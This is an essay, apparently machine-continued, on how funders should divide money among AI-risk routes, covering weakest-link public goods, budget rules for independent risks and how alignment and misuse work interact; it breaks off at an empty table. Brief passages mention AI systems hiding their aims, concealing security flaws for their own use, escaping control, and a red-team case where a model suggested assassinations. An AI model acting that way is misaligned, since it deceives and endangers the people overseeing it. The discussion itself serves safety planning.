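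Suppose two foundations have budgets of 9 and 1, and safety equals the smaller of the amounts spent on alignment research and on work against misuse. If the first foundation can pay only for alignment and the second only for work against misuse, safety is 1. If the first can pay for either, it can move 4 units to work against misuse, which raises safety to 5 without any new money, even though the foundations' contributions are as unequal as before. If the foundations instead have 5 each and both spend everything on alignment, their contributions are equal but safety is 0, because work against misuse receives nothing. Matching what other funders give can therefore be a terrible policy for a foundation that can choose its field, although it is the right one for an islander with his own stretch of shore.

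International aid provides a worked case of a contributor who can pay for somebody else's link. In the model of Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, a rich country R and a poor country P each spend g on protection at home and may spend h on protection in the other country. The total is

G = min{g_R + h_P, g_P + h_R}

Suppose the countries have wealth of 9 and 1, and each would ideally spend half its wealth on protection. If neither can help the other, the poor country spends at most 0.5, and the rich country has no reason to spend more. If the rich country can give cash, the model's best outcome is a gift of 2.33, after which both countries spend 1.67. If the rich country can pay for the poor country's protection directly, it spends 2.25 in each country, and the poor country spends nothing. Protection is then 4.5 times the level without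 aid, even though the rich country cares only about its own welfare.

The best direction for a gift depends on the aggregation rule. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, compare countries that differ only in wealth. Under the weakest-link rule, a gift from the richer country to the poorer one raises the level of the public good, as long as the richer country remains richer. Under best shot, the same gift lowers that level because it takes money from the country that would have made the largest effort. If contributions add up and both countries are contributing, the gift has no effect on the level, since each country changes its contribution by the amount it gave or received.

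In a best-shot example from Cornes and Hartley, two players have 8 each, and one contributes 4 while the other contributes nothing. If the contributor instead gives 4 to the other player, who then has 12, the recipient contributes 6 and both are better off. By the same reasoning, a funder of research that only one team needs to complete might give everything to the strongest team.

A foundation that can pay for any task is therefore like someone who owns the whole island. It has to decide how to allocate its money, but it doesn't have to persuade a neighbour to build. Few funders are in that position. A foundation cannot pass a law, and it cannot secure a company's model weights without the company's consent. For those tasks, its money helps only if the government or company accepts it and acts.

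A single task can also have a weakest link. DNA screening is one layer of protection against misuse, but many firms have to carry it out. If nine firms refuse a customer, the customer can try a tenth, so the layer is roughly as good as the laxest firm that can make the order. More money for the nine strict firms would raise total spending on screening but do almost nothing for safety. The formula for Tₖ adds up the money spent on each task, so it can hide such a gap.

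### Sorting AI safety by rule

Blomquist and Siegel, with co-authors from several countries, applied the three basic rules to AI in a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in March 2025. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give an example for each:

| Rule | Example in AI safety | Comparison or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | Developing standards for safety assessment together | Controls on ozone-depleting chemicals needed both producing and consuming nations |
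| Weakest link | Basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI | A disease that arises in one country can cross borders |
| Single best shot | Breakthroughs in formal verification or robustness | Everyone could use the technique once somebody finds it |

The example of assessment standards fits its rule worst. Cuts in ozone-depleting emissions add up, because a tonne cut in one country offsets a tonne released in another. Adopting assessment standards is closer to a weakest link, because stricter assessment in one country cannot make up for its absence in another if developers can move easily. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Writing the standards is nearer to best shot, because although tests and evidence from many groups may add up, one good standard is enough for everybody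 to copy.

Monitoring is a better example, though "all jurisdictions" is too broad if it means that every country matters equally. A country where nobody can train or run a dangerous system adds little risk by not monitoring, and Blomquist and colleagues accept that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. Among the countries that matter, the rule depends on whether the danger can move. If developers stay where they are and those in each country might cause an accident independently, monitoring in half the countries removes part of the risk, and the countries are weaker links. If a reckless developer can move to the least monitored country, monitoring in all the others achieves much less. Published model weights make the second case more likely, because anyone with a copy needs only enough computing power to run it.

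Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification. Finding a method that works for advanced AI could well be a best-shot problem, since a second group that proves the same thing a year later adds little. For robustness techniques, better shot seems more accurate, because Dung and Mai's argument for combining techniques with different weaknesses implies that the second-best technique is worth having if it fails in different cases from the best. In both fields, a discovery protects only the systems whose developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues say that concentrated research must be accompanied by global distribution of the results. Distribution follows a different rule from discovery, because a proof technique that four of five leading developers adopt does not protect the fifth developer's systems.

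All three examples concern how contributors' efforts combine within a single task. A government could use them to decide whether to seek partners for monitoring or to back a single laboratory working on verification, but not to decide how to split its budget between the two. The split depends on whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. If verification could prove that a system will never act outside its permissions, monitors would have less to catch, so the two would be substitutes. If developers would verify their systems only where monitors could detect unverified ones, more monitoring would make research on verification more valuable, so the two would be complements.

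## How to divide a budget when survival is a product

A funder dividing money between routes needs to know how much the safety of one route affects the value of work on another. When the routes are independent, their survival probabilities multiply (S = p₁p₂), and the effect depends on how large the risks are. If each route carries a 10% risk, cutting one risk to 5% raises survival from 81% to 85.5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If the other route's risk is instead 90%, the same cut raises survival from 9% to 9.5%, a gain of half a point.

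The return on making one route safer is thus the survival probability of the other, which is Birnbaum's measure for a series structure. In terms of money, if the funder spends x on the first route and y on the second, then

∂²S/∂x∂y = p₁′(x) × p₂′(y)

where p₁′ and p₂′ are the rates at which spending raises each survival probability. This is positive whenever money helps on both routes, so independent routes are always complements, provided that work on one has no effect on the other. They may be very weak complements, however. Cutting the second risk from 10% to 5% raises the return on the first route by less than 6%, while cutting it from 90% to 80% doubles that return.

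When the risks are large, the better of two projects can be the one that adds fewer percentage points to a survival probability. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the first probability to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% adds eight times as many percentage points but makes that chance only 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. The first project is better because a product depends on proportional gains, and it multiplies a survival probability by 2.25 while the second only doubles one.

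Elga credits the philosopher Toby Ord with an earlier discussion of this effect, in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), where Ord also notes that it makes little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Vasco Grilo pressed that objection when Elga presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. In one of the paper's examples the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a survival probability of less than 0.08%. Grilo thinks humanity's chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%. In that case the product is almost the same as a sum:

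(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁r₂

With two risks of 1%, the last term is only 0.01 of a percentage point. A funder can then ignore it and buy the largest reduction in risk per dollar, whichever route it comes from. Grilo argued that even risks of 10% are low enough for this.

Elga replied with a formula. If two routes have survival probabilities s₁ and s₂, and s₁ is lower, a small increase in s₁ is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as an equal increase in s₂. When the probabilities are 90% and 99%, an improvement on the more dangerous route is worth 10% more, and when they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. He agreed that the difference is modest when every survival probability is above 90%.

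A 10% difference is probably much smaller than the error in any estimate of what a research grant achieves, so on Grilo's figures a funder would do better to refine those estimates than to adjust for the product. The product matters much more if Soares was right to put the chance of ruin above 90%. If two equal and independent routes accounted for a 90% risk, each would have a survival probability of about 32%, and closing one completely would more than triple the return on the other. Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100, as quoted in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. If two such routes accounted for all of that risk, closing one would raise the return on the other by less than 10%. So people who accept the product model can still disagree about whether complementarity should affect a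 budget, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Where the next dollar should go

Elga and colleagues worked out the best division for a simple case. A decision-maker has a budget T to divide among n independent risks. Humanity would survive risk i with probability sᵢ if she spent nothing on it. Each dollar she spends on that risk raises this probability by the same amount, aᵢ, the risk's addressability. Her budget is too small to eliminate any of the risks, even if she spends it all in one place. If vᵢ is the amount she spends on risk i, overall survival is

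S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

The logarithm of S is a sum with one term for each risk, and the derivative of that sum with respect to vᵢ is

aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ) = 1 / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ)

The next dollar therefore does the most good where sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ is smallest. Elga and colleagues call the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ the complacency of a risk, because a high value means that humanity will probably survive the risk or that money does little to reduce it, and either is a reason to leave it alone. The ratio is an amount of money, and each dollar spent on a risk adds one dollar to it. So the decision-maker spends only on the risk with the lowest ratio until it reaches the second lowest, then splits each further dollar evenly between those two until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out.

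Written as a formula, with cᵢ for the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, the rule is

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

for the k risks with the lowest ratios, and zero for the rest. Here c̄ is the average ratio of those k risks, and k is the largest number for which the last of them still receives something. Each funded risk gets an equal share of the budget, plus or minus the distance between its ratio and the average.

Suppose the survival probability is 0.5 for misuse and 0.6 for loss of control, and that spending the whole budget on either risk would raise its survival probability to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 for misuse or 0.3 for loss of control. The ratio of current survival probability to possible gain is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for misuse and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for loss of control, with an average of 1.625. Misuse gets 0.5 + (1.625 − 1.25) = 87.5% of the budget, and loss of control gets 12.5%.

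| Share of budget on misuse | Survive misuse | Survive loss of control | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| 57% | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.531 |
| 75% | 0.800 | 0.675 | 0.540 |
| 87.5% | 0.850 | 0.638 | 0.542 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.540 |

Spending nothing gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.300. An even split reaches 0.525. Someone who believes in a strict weakest link would make the two routes equally safe, which is the 57% row. Both divisions are worse than spending everything on misuse. Choosing the right route matters far more here than getting the proportions right. The best division beats putting everything on misuse by only 0.2 of a percentage point, but it beats putting everything on the other route by more than nine points.

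Complementarity makes the second route gradually more attractive as the funder spends on the first. Initially, the return per full budget spent is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for misuse and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for loss of control. Spending on misuse doesn't change the first return but raises the second, because the world becomes more likely to survive long enough for loss of control to matter. The two returns are equal when the survival probability for misuse reaches 0.8, which takes 75% of the budget. A funder with 75% of this budget or less should therefore spend all of it on misuse.

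A funder facing two routes should generally support only one unless her budget is larger than the gap between their ratios, so complementarity alone does not imply an even split. The gap can be wide even when the routes are nearly alike. Suppose one route has a survival probability of 90% and another 95%, and that $100 million buys one percentage point on either. The ratios of survival probability to gain per dollar are then $9 billion and $9.5 billion, so a foundation with less than $500 million should spend everything on the first route. (The baseline probabilities already include the effects of other funders' work.) Splitting the money evenly would make little difference, however. With $100 million, concentrating raises overall survival by 0.95 percentage points and an even split raises it by 0.93.

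A well-guarded route that responds poorly to money may warrant no new funding from any funder. If we add a third route to the numerical case, with a survival probability of 0.8 and a gain of 0.1 from the whole budget, its ratio of survival probability to gain is 8. That is far above the other two ratios, so the division between misuse and loss of control does not change. The best plan is to spend none of the budget on the third route, even though it still carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Safety's need for a block on every route therefore doesn't imply that each block needs new money now.

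All of this assumes that returns never diminish. Elga and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for most real cases and say that a more complicated version could drop it. One more dollar should then raise survival by the same proportion on every funded route. Suppose that misuse carries a 20% risk and loss of control a 10% risk, and that every $100 million halves the remaining risk on either. The best plan spends the first $100 million on misuse, which brings both risks to 10%, and splits the rest evenly. A funder who ignored the product and minimized the sum of the two risks would divide her money the same way. In this example, the reason to spread money is that returns on each route diminish, and complementarity adds nothing. The case for concentrating is stronger if a programme needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything.

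### Asking 2,072 people to save the world

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in this way. In November 2023 they recruited 1,199 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played the executive director of an organisation for reducing existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how far the money would reduce it. Their aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened. They had to pass a comprehension check before they began and a catch trial during the study, which tested whether they were following the task, and 783 of them finished successfully.

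The researchers wrote 120 problems whose best answers ranged from putting all the money toward one disaster to splitting it almost evenly among three. This meant nobody could do consistently well by always concentrating the money or always spreading it. Each participant answered six problems, and each problem drew about 39 answers.

Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one disaster gets everything and 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best answers had an average entropy of 0.83, and the participants' answers averaged 1.03. Other researchers have found that pension savers also tend to divide their contributions equally among whatever funds they see. Part of the evenness may come from averaging, because Elga and colleagues describe the bias in mean allocations. If half the participants put everything on one disaster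 and half put everything on another, the mean would be an even split between the two, even though nobody had chosen it.

The other mistake was giving too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive, although participants correctly gave more to those that money could do more about. Elga and colleagues fitted a rule of thumb to participants' answers that separately adds money for a disaster's addressability and subtracts money for its baseline survival probability. The weights were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for survival. When they fitted the same rule to the best answers, the weights were 2.98 and 3.63. Participants therefore gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, and survival only about 27%. The fitted rule also matched participants' answers better than the optimal model did, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.74.

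In the misuse and loss-of-control case, the fitted rule would put about 61% of the money on misuse and give a survival probability of 0.533, compared with the best possible 0.542. This is a rough illustration, because the researchers fitted the rule to problems with three disasters.

The participants may have understood the aim but been unable to work out the ratios in their heads. In January 2024 the researchers gave the same 120 problems to new participants, this time described in terms of avoiding disasters instead of suffering them. One group (797 people who finished and passed the catch trial) saw three numbers for each disaster: the present chance of avoiding it, the gain from spending the whole budget on it, and the resulting chance. A second group of 492 people also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding the disaster. Seeing this factor spared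 participants most of the arithmetic, because a higher factor always goes with a lower complacency ratio. In the case above, the factor would be 1.8 for misuse and 1.5 for loss of control.

Neither presentation helped. The answers correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those of the first experiment, but at only 0.52 with the optimal model in both groups. The weight on survival fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the catch trial, compared with about 34% in the other conditions.

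Elga and colleagues conclude that presentation had very little effect. They compared mean allocations between conditions with t-tests and found a difference of exactly zero, but this isn't evidence for their conclusion, because the three shares in every problem add up to one and the mean share is therefore a third however people choose. They also ran a regression designed for shares that add up to one, and again found no significant effect. The new presentations didn't improve the answers, and the lower correlations with the optimal model suggest they may have made them slightly worse.

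Elga and colleagues suggest that funders compare whole plans. A committee that sees the risk reduction per dollar for each of two projects has to combine the figures mentally, and people seem to do this badly. If it sees instead that an even split gives a survival probability of 52.5% and spending 87.5% of the budget on misuse gives 54.2%, it only has to pick the larger number. Nobody has yet run the experiment with professional grantmakers or policymakers, and Elga and colleagues say someone should before drawing stronger conclusions about how societies ought to decide.

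The size of the risks in the experiment also matters. The researchers drew the survival probabilities at random from 1% to 99%, so many of the imaginary worlds were close to doomed, which is where ignoring survival probabilities does the most harm. If every survival probability were above 90%, someone who looked only at addressability would be nearly right about which risk to choose. Spreading the money evenly would still be a mistake, because with linear returns and small risks, nearly all of it should usually go to the most addressable risk.

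### Risks outside the budget

Most funders can affect only some of the risks they face. Suppose the funder can do nothing about the third route in the numerical case. If the probability of surviving that route is 80%, every figure in the last column of the table shrinks by a fifth, but the best share for misuse is still 87.5%. That share would be the same if the probability were 10%. The third route does change how much the whole budget achieves. With no third route, the best plan adds about 24 percentage points of survival. With an 80% chance of surviving the third route it adds 19, and with a 10% chance it adds 2.4. So a foundation that has already committed its money to the first two routes can ignore the third when dividing the money, but a donor still choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to take it into account.

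Thorstad makes a parallel argument about time. In *High risk, low reward*, he uses a simple model of Ord's in which each century humanity survives has the same value v and each carries the same extinction risk r. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. The value of surviving this century depends on surviving later ones, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off this century's risk is worth a hundred times as much if the risk per century is 0.2% as it is at 20%. On this model, people who think the world is in great danger have less reason to value a fixed reduction in the danger. A later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), applies the point to a published estimate that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. Adding a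 background risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", after which risk will fall to a very low level for good. If that is right, getting through this century is worth far more, but Thorstad thinks the evidence for it is weak.

### Catastrophes with survivors

Background risk can also increase the value of preventing a given catastrophe. This happens in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) because each catastrophe leaves people alive but permanently cuts their consumption by some fraction.

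In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless prevented, and each will halve consumption. Consumption starts at 1, and welfare at each of two dates is −1/C, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are poorer. If neither catastrophe is prevented, future consumption is a quarter and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Preventing one at no cost raises welfare to −3, and preventing both raises it to −2. The first prevention is worth 2 and the second only 1, so the two preventions are substitutes. If each catastrophe killed everybody instead, preventing only one would achieve nothing, and the two preventions would be perfect complements.

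Prevention has a cost, however, and Martin and Pindyck measure both the cost and the benefit as shares of consumption. The benefit is society's willingness to pay, w, which is the largest share it would permanently give up to be rid of a threat. The cost, τ, is the permanent tax that would pay for prevention. In the example, society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe if that were the only threat, and 40% if the other were also coming. It would give up 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% from adding the two separate amounts, because people who have already paid 40% feel any further sacrifice more sharply.

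Now suppose that preventing either catastrophe costs 35%. An analyst who assessed each project separately would approve both, since 40% is more than 35%. Doing nothing gives a welfare of −5, preventing one catastrophe gives −4.62, and preventing both gives −4.73. The best policy is therefore to prevent exactly one, and it doesn't matter which, since they are equally bad.

For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck derive a rule that they sum up as "benefits add but costs multiply". It converts each benefit and cost into units of welfare:

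B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The parameter η (eta), which they take to be above 1, is a measure of risk aversion. It sets how fast an extra unit of consumption gains value as people get poorer. At η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Society should then prevent the set of catastrophes with the largest value of

(1 + the sum of their B's) / (the product of their (1 + K)'s)

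If society is already going to prevent catastrophe 1, it should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. This threshold rises with the benefit of preventing catastrophe 1. In one of the paper's examples, with η at 3, preventing catastrophe 2 would be worth 20% of consumption and cost 10%, but society still should not prevent it, because preventing catastrophe 1 is worth 60%.

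Under the rule, dealing with the worst threat first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck consider three catastrophes, with η set to 2. Preventing the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score under the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
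| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

If society could prevent only one catastrophe, it should choose the first. But the best plan leaves that one out, so society wouldn't find it by preventing the most serious catastrophe and then deciding what to do next. In general, an analyst has to compare every possible combination of catastrophes to prevent, and seven catastrophes give 128 combinations.

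The same problem can arise with small projects if there are enough of them. If preventing each of many minor catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them when η is 2, and only six when η is 4. When partial prevention is possible, and its cost builds up steadily with the amount prevented, Martin and Pindyck find that society should normally prevent each catastrophe completely or not at all, with at most one exception. This resembles the advice to small funders in the product model, although the reasons differ. In both cases the best plan leaves out some projects that look worthwhile by themselves.

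The paper applies the rule to seven threats: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Each would be worth preventing if it were the only threat. With η at 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and climate change. With η at 4, it should prevent all of them except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough, and they rely on subjective estimates for threats such as nuclear terrorism. The list's instability is a better guide than the list itself, since a moderate change in η, over which economists disagree, turns climate change from a threat to accept into one to prevent.

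Little of this applies to a foundation dividing grants. The projects in the table of three each cost between a fifth and a third of total consumption, and even averting one of the seven real threats costs 1% to 4%. Private grants for AI safety are far too small to make the world noticeably poorer, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when total costs and benefits are small, or when η equals 1. The rule would matter more to governments considering a measure that would cost several per cent of output, such as a long halt to AI development, alongside equally expensive plans for pandemics and the climate.

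Accounting for deaths changes the size of these effects. A later paper by Martin and Pindyck, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), combines economic disasters with pandemics that kill a random part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. It values deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to slightly reduce their chance of dying, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. Estimates average about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. On that basis, with η at 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26% fall in everybody's consumption. Martin and Pindyck estimate that preventing future pandemics is worth more than 10% of consumption.

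The two threats still interact as they did in the earlier paper. A greater danger of economic disaster makes preventing pandemics more valuable, and vice versa, but preventing both is worth less than the sum of the values of preventing each one. Because deadly catastrophes do so much more harm, they also influence other decisions more. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin 2017), an early version of the work, suggests that preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

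This method works less well the closer a catastrophe comes to killing everyone. The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, and Martin and Pindyck accept that people might pay much more to avoid certain death. They consider using it reasonable for pandemics, since even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying.

Deaths also make survival a product again, because each pandemic in the 2020 model kills a fraction of the people still alive, and the surviving fractions multiply. If each of two pandemics would kill 5%, preventing the second saves 5% of the original population when the first never happens, and 4.75% when it does. At this scale the complementarity is too slight to matter. But if the first killed 90%, preventing the second would save only 0.5% of the original population, because most people would already be dead.

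## Are the routes to AI catastrophe strict weakest links?

The product formula treats the routes as independent. If they aren't, the same two risks can behave like strict weakest links, or preventing one may have no effect on the value of preventing the other. Suppose misuse has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and loss of control a 20% chance. Survival then depends on how much the two dangers overlap:

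S = 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two risks, and r₁₂ is the chance that each danger would be enough to cause catastrophe on its own.

| How the risks relate | Overlap r₁₂ | Survival | Survival if loss-of-control risk halves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never threaten the same future | 0% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| They are independent | 6% | 56% | 63% | 7 points |
| Loss of control threatens only futures that misuse would ruin anyway | 20% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

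Preventing loss of control averts a catastrophe only in futures where misuse would not have caused one anyway. If the two dangers never occur in the same future, preventing loss of control helps in every future where AI systems would have escaped control. The 10-point gain is then the same whatever the risk from misuse, and the two kinds of work are neither complements nor substitutes. If the overlap is complete, so that the smaller danger occurs only in futures where the larger one does too, work on the smaller risk achieves nothing until somebody reduces the larger one. This is the strict weakest link, and it requires an unusual world. For example, rogue AI systems might be able to kill everyone only with an engineered virus, in a world so badly defended that a terrorist would have released one anyway.

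Risks can overlap even when the catastrophes are sorted into separate categories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, meant to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. Critch and Tsimerman call it "tautological" that humanity must prevent all five to survive. They make the categories mutually exclusive by putting each scenario in the first one that fits. If a war between drone armies would kill everyone in 2040, and a private group's virus would otherwise have done so a year later, the taxonomy lists one extinction, caused by states. Preventing only the war would move the extinction to the individuals category and delay it by a year. A funder who adds up the probabilities of the five categories gets the total risk right but may overestimate how much preventing one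 of them would reduce it.

### Shared causes

In several of the stories that Critch and Tsimerman use to illustrate their categories, catastrophe happens partly because robots learn to run mines, factories and farms without people. In the accidental story, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about states, countries that no longer need to trade with each other arm themselves with automated drones, whose counterattacks escalate into a world war. In the story about institutions, robotics companies become strong enough to fight governments, and one of them releases a pathogen. Slowing the automation of heavy industry would make all three less likely.

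To see how a shared cause affects a budget, suppose there is a 50% chance that companies rush powerful AI into use. In a rush, misuse has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe and loss of control independently has a 40% chance. Without a rush, both risks are zero. The overall risks are still 30% and 20%, but they overlap more than independent risks would, so the chance of survival is 62% instead of 56%.

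| What the funder does | Survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | |
| Halves the risk of loss of control in a rush | 66% | 4 points |
| Halves both risks in a rush | 78% | 16 points |
| Halves the chance of a rush | 81% | 19 points |

Halving the chance of a rush lowers the chance of catastrophe more than halving the risks of misuse and loss of control does, although either change brings those overall risks down to 15% and 10%. This is because avoiding a rush prevents both outcomes, while a world saved from misuse during a rush may still suffer loss of control.

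Making a rush less likely also reduces the benefit of other work. After the chance of a rush has halved, halving the risk of loss of control gains only 2 points instead of 4. So a measure against a shared cause substitutes for work on each route, even though work on one route still complements work on the other.

### Measures that guard several routes

The broadest measure is to stop AI from becoming more powerful. A successful ban would deprive terrorists of a weapon and leave no powerful system to go rogue. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses enforcing a ban through the specialised chips used to train large models. These chips are scarce and very hard to manufacture, and governments might monitor how buyers use them or forbid production of the most capable ones. The obstacles are political. People disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, developers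 stand to gain a lot by continuing, and each can expect its rivals to continue if it stops.

Controlling who can develop or copy powerful systems is less drastic. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends restricting access to very large computing clusters and protecting model weights from theft. Both measures limit how many careless developers could release an unsafe system and keep dangerous systems away from people who would use them to do harm. The case for protecting weights is especially strong because anyone who has them can largely remove a language model's safety features for a few hundred dollars on consumer-grade computers, as Guest and colleagues report.

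These controls leave gaps. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice doesn't need its weights, and securing the weights doesn't fix a developer's own misaligned system. As algorithms improve, a given level of ability also tends to require less computing power, so a fixed compute limit catches less over time.

Controls on access may increase another kind of misuse. Guest and colleagues warn that restricting large clusters could concentrate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that if a small group had a near-monopoly on AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work, the group could take control of everyone else. A government that allowed only three companies to train such systems would reduce the risk from terrorists but increase the risk from those companies.

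Fields that compete for money can still share research problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics has dealt more with injustice and harms already happening, but both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Even so, 95.4% of the papers were classed as disengaged, based on a language model's scores for how far each paper dealt with the other field and combined that field's ideas with its own. The two fields' results can still complement each other. For example, a method for explaining an AI system's decisions might expose both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous hidden aim.

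### Work that makes another route cheaper to block

Testing and regulation are the clearest complements. Under the licensing schemes that Cappelen and colleagues describe, a developer has to show that its model lacks dangerous abilities before releasing it. Without a way to measure those abilities, the regulator has to guess, and without the power to block a release, it has to rely on the developer to act on an alarming test result. This pair comes closer to a strict weakest link than any pair of routes does, although a responsible company may act on a bad result without being forced to.

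Testing has to be good enough to reveal problems that a developer would prefer not to find. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems, because auditors have less incentive than the developer to conclude that a system is safe. They also want evidence that could reveal whether a system is pretending to share its developer's aims. Research on detecting deception is therefore useful to regulators as well as to the engineers who correct the system.

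Governance can also give technical research more time. Guest and colleagues say society should want safeguards to advance quickly relative to dangerous abilities, which a slower race would help to achieve. But they also mention the view that alignment research is best done later, when researchers will know what risky systems look like and can use advanced AI to help. If so, a year's delay would help more when dangerous systems are close than it would now, though a delay at any time helps little if no researchers are ready to use it.

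Progress on alignment might in turn make misuse easier to prevent. Guest and colleagues suggest protecting society from AI-assisted hackers by repairing security flaws in advance. A trustworthy AI system could search for those flaws faster than human engineers, while a system with hidden aims might conceal some of them for its own use. However, attackers can use similar systems to find flaws, so defenders benefit only if they repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

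### Work that can worsen another route

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a dilemma in alignment, because a misaligned system might take control of humanity and an aligned one might help its owners do so. They think many current alignment techniques make serious misuse more likely. The paper that introduced AI feedback, in which one model's ratings train another, concedes that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

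OpenAI, for example, first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to refuse harmful requests. As Guest and colleagues recount, a tester of the earlier version role-played as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

In the same example, OpenAI used human feedback both to make the model helpful and to make it refuse, so alignment research and misuse prevention need not conflict. Better alignment lowers the risk of misuse when the system follows a responsible developer's intentions, because it should then reject malicious users' requests. But it raises that risk if the developer is malicious or a thief has retrained the model.

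Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several ways to avoid a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. A system might serve everyone's interests, so its owners could not use it to exploit others. It might have limited goals, which give it less reason to seek power. Or it might share its owners' present goals without adopting new ones as they change their minds, which would make it less useful for a long plot. But that system could become misaligned as its owners' goals change. Partial alignment might even combine the two dangers, if a system obeyed well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack but not well enough to stay under control.

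Suppose alignment research halves a 20% risk of loss of control but increases the risk of misuse by a fifth, and that the risks are otherwise independent. Weight security can then make alignment research much more valuable.

| Risk of misuse before the research | Gain with no side effect | Gain if misuse risk rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (weights easy to steal) | 7 points | 1.6 points |
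| 10% (weights secure) | 9 points | 7.2 points |

Securing the weights makes alignment research about 1.3 times as valuable if the research doesn't increase the risk of misuse, and 4.5 times as valuable if it does. So an increase in that risk is usually a reason to fund protection against misuse alongside alignment research. It is a reason to stop funding the research only if the added risk outweighs the benefit, which happens once the research adds about 8 percentage points to a 30% risk of misuse.

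Safety research can also speed up AI development, as Nielsen argues. Guest and colleagues give the example of work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, which inspired a method for handling longer texts. Techniques that make a model more dependable also attract customers, whose money pays for the next model. The technical spillovers are probably a small part of total AI progress, since many people are already trying to make AI more capable, but the commercial effect seems harder to dismiss.

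Partial success creates a different danger, that a system becomes safe enough to sell but not safe enough to be good for the world. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose releasing a system is worth $100 billion to its developer and $300 billion to society as a whole. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, of which the developer would bear $500 billion. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society benefits only if it is below 3%.

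| Chance of catastrophe if released | Expected value to society without licensing | With a licence limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|
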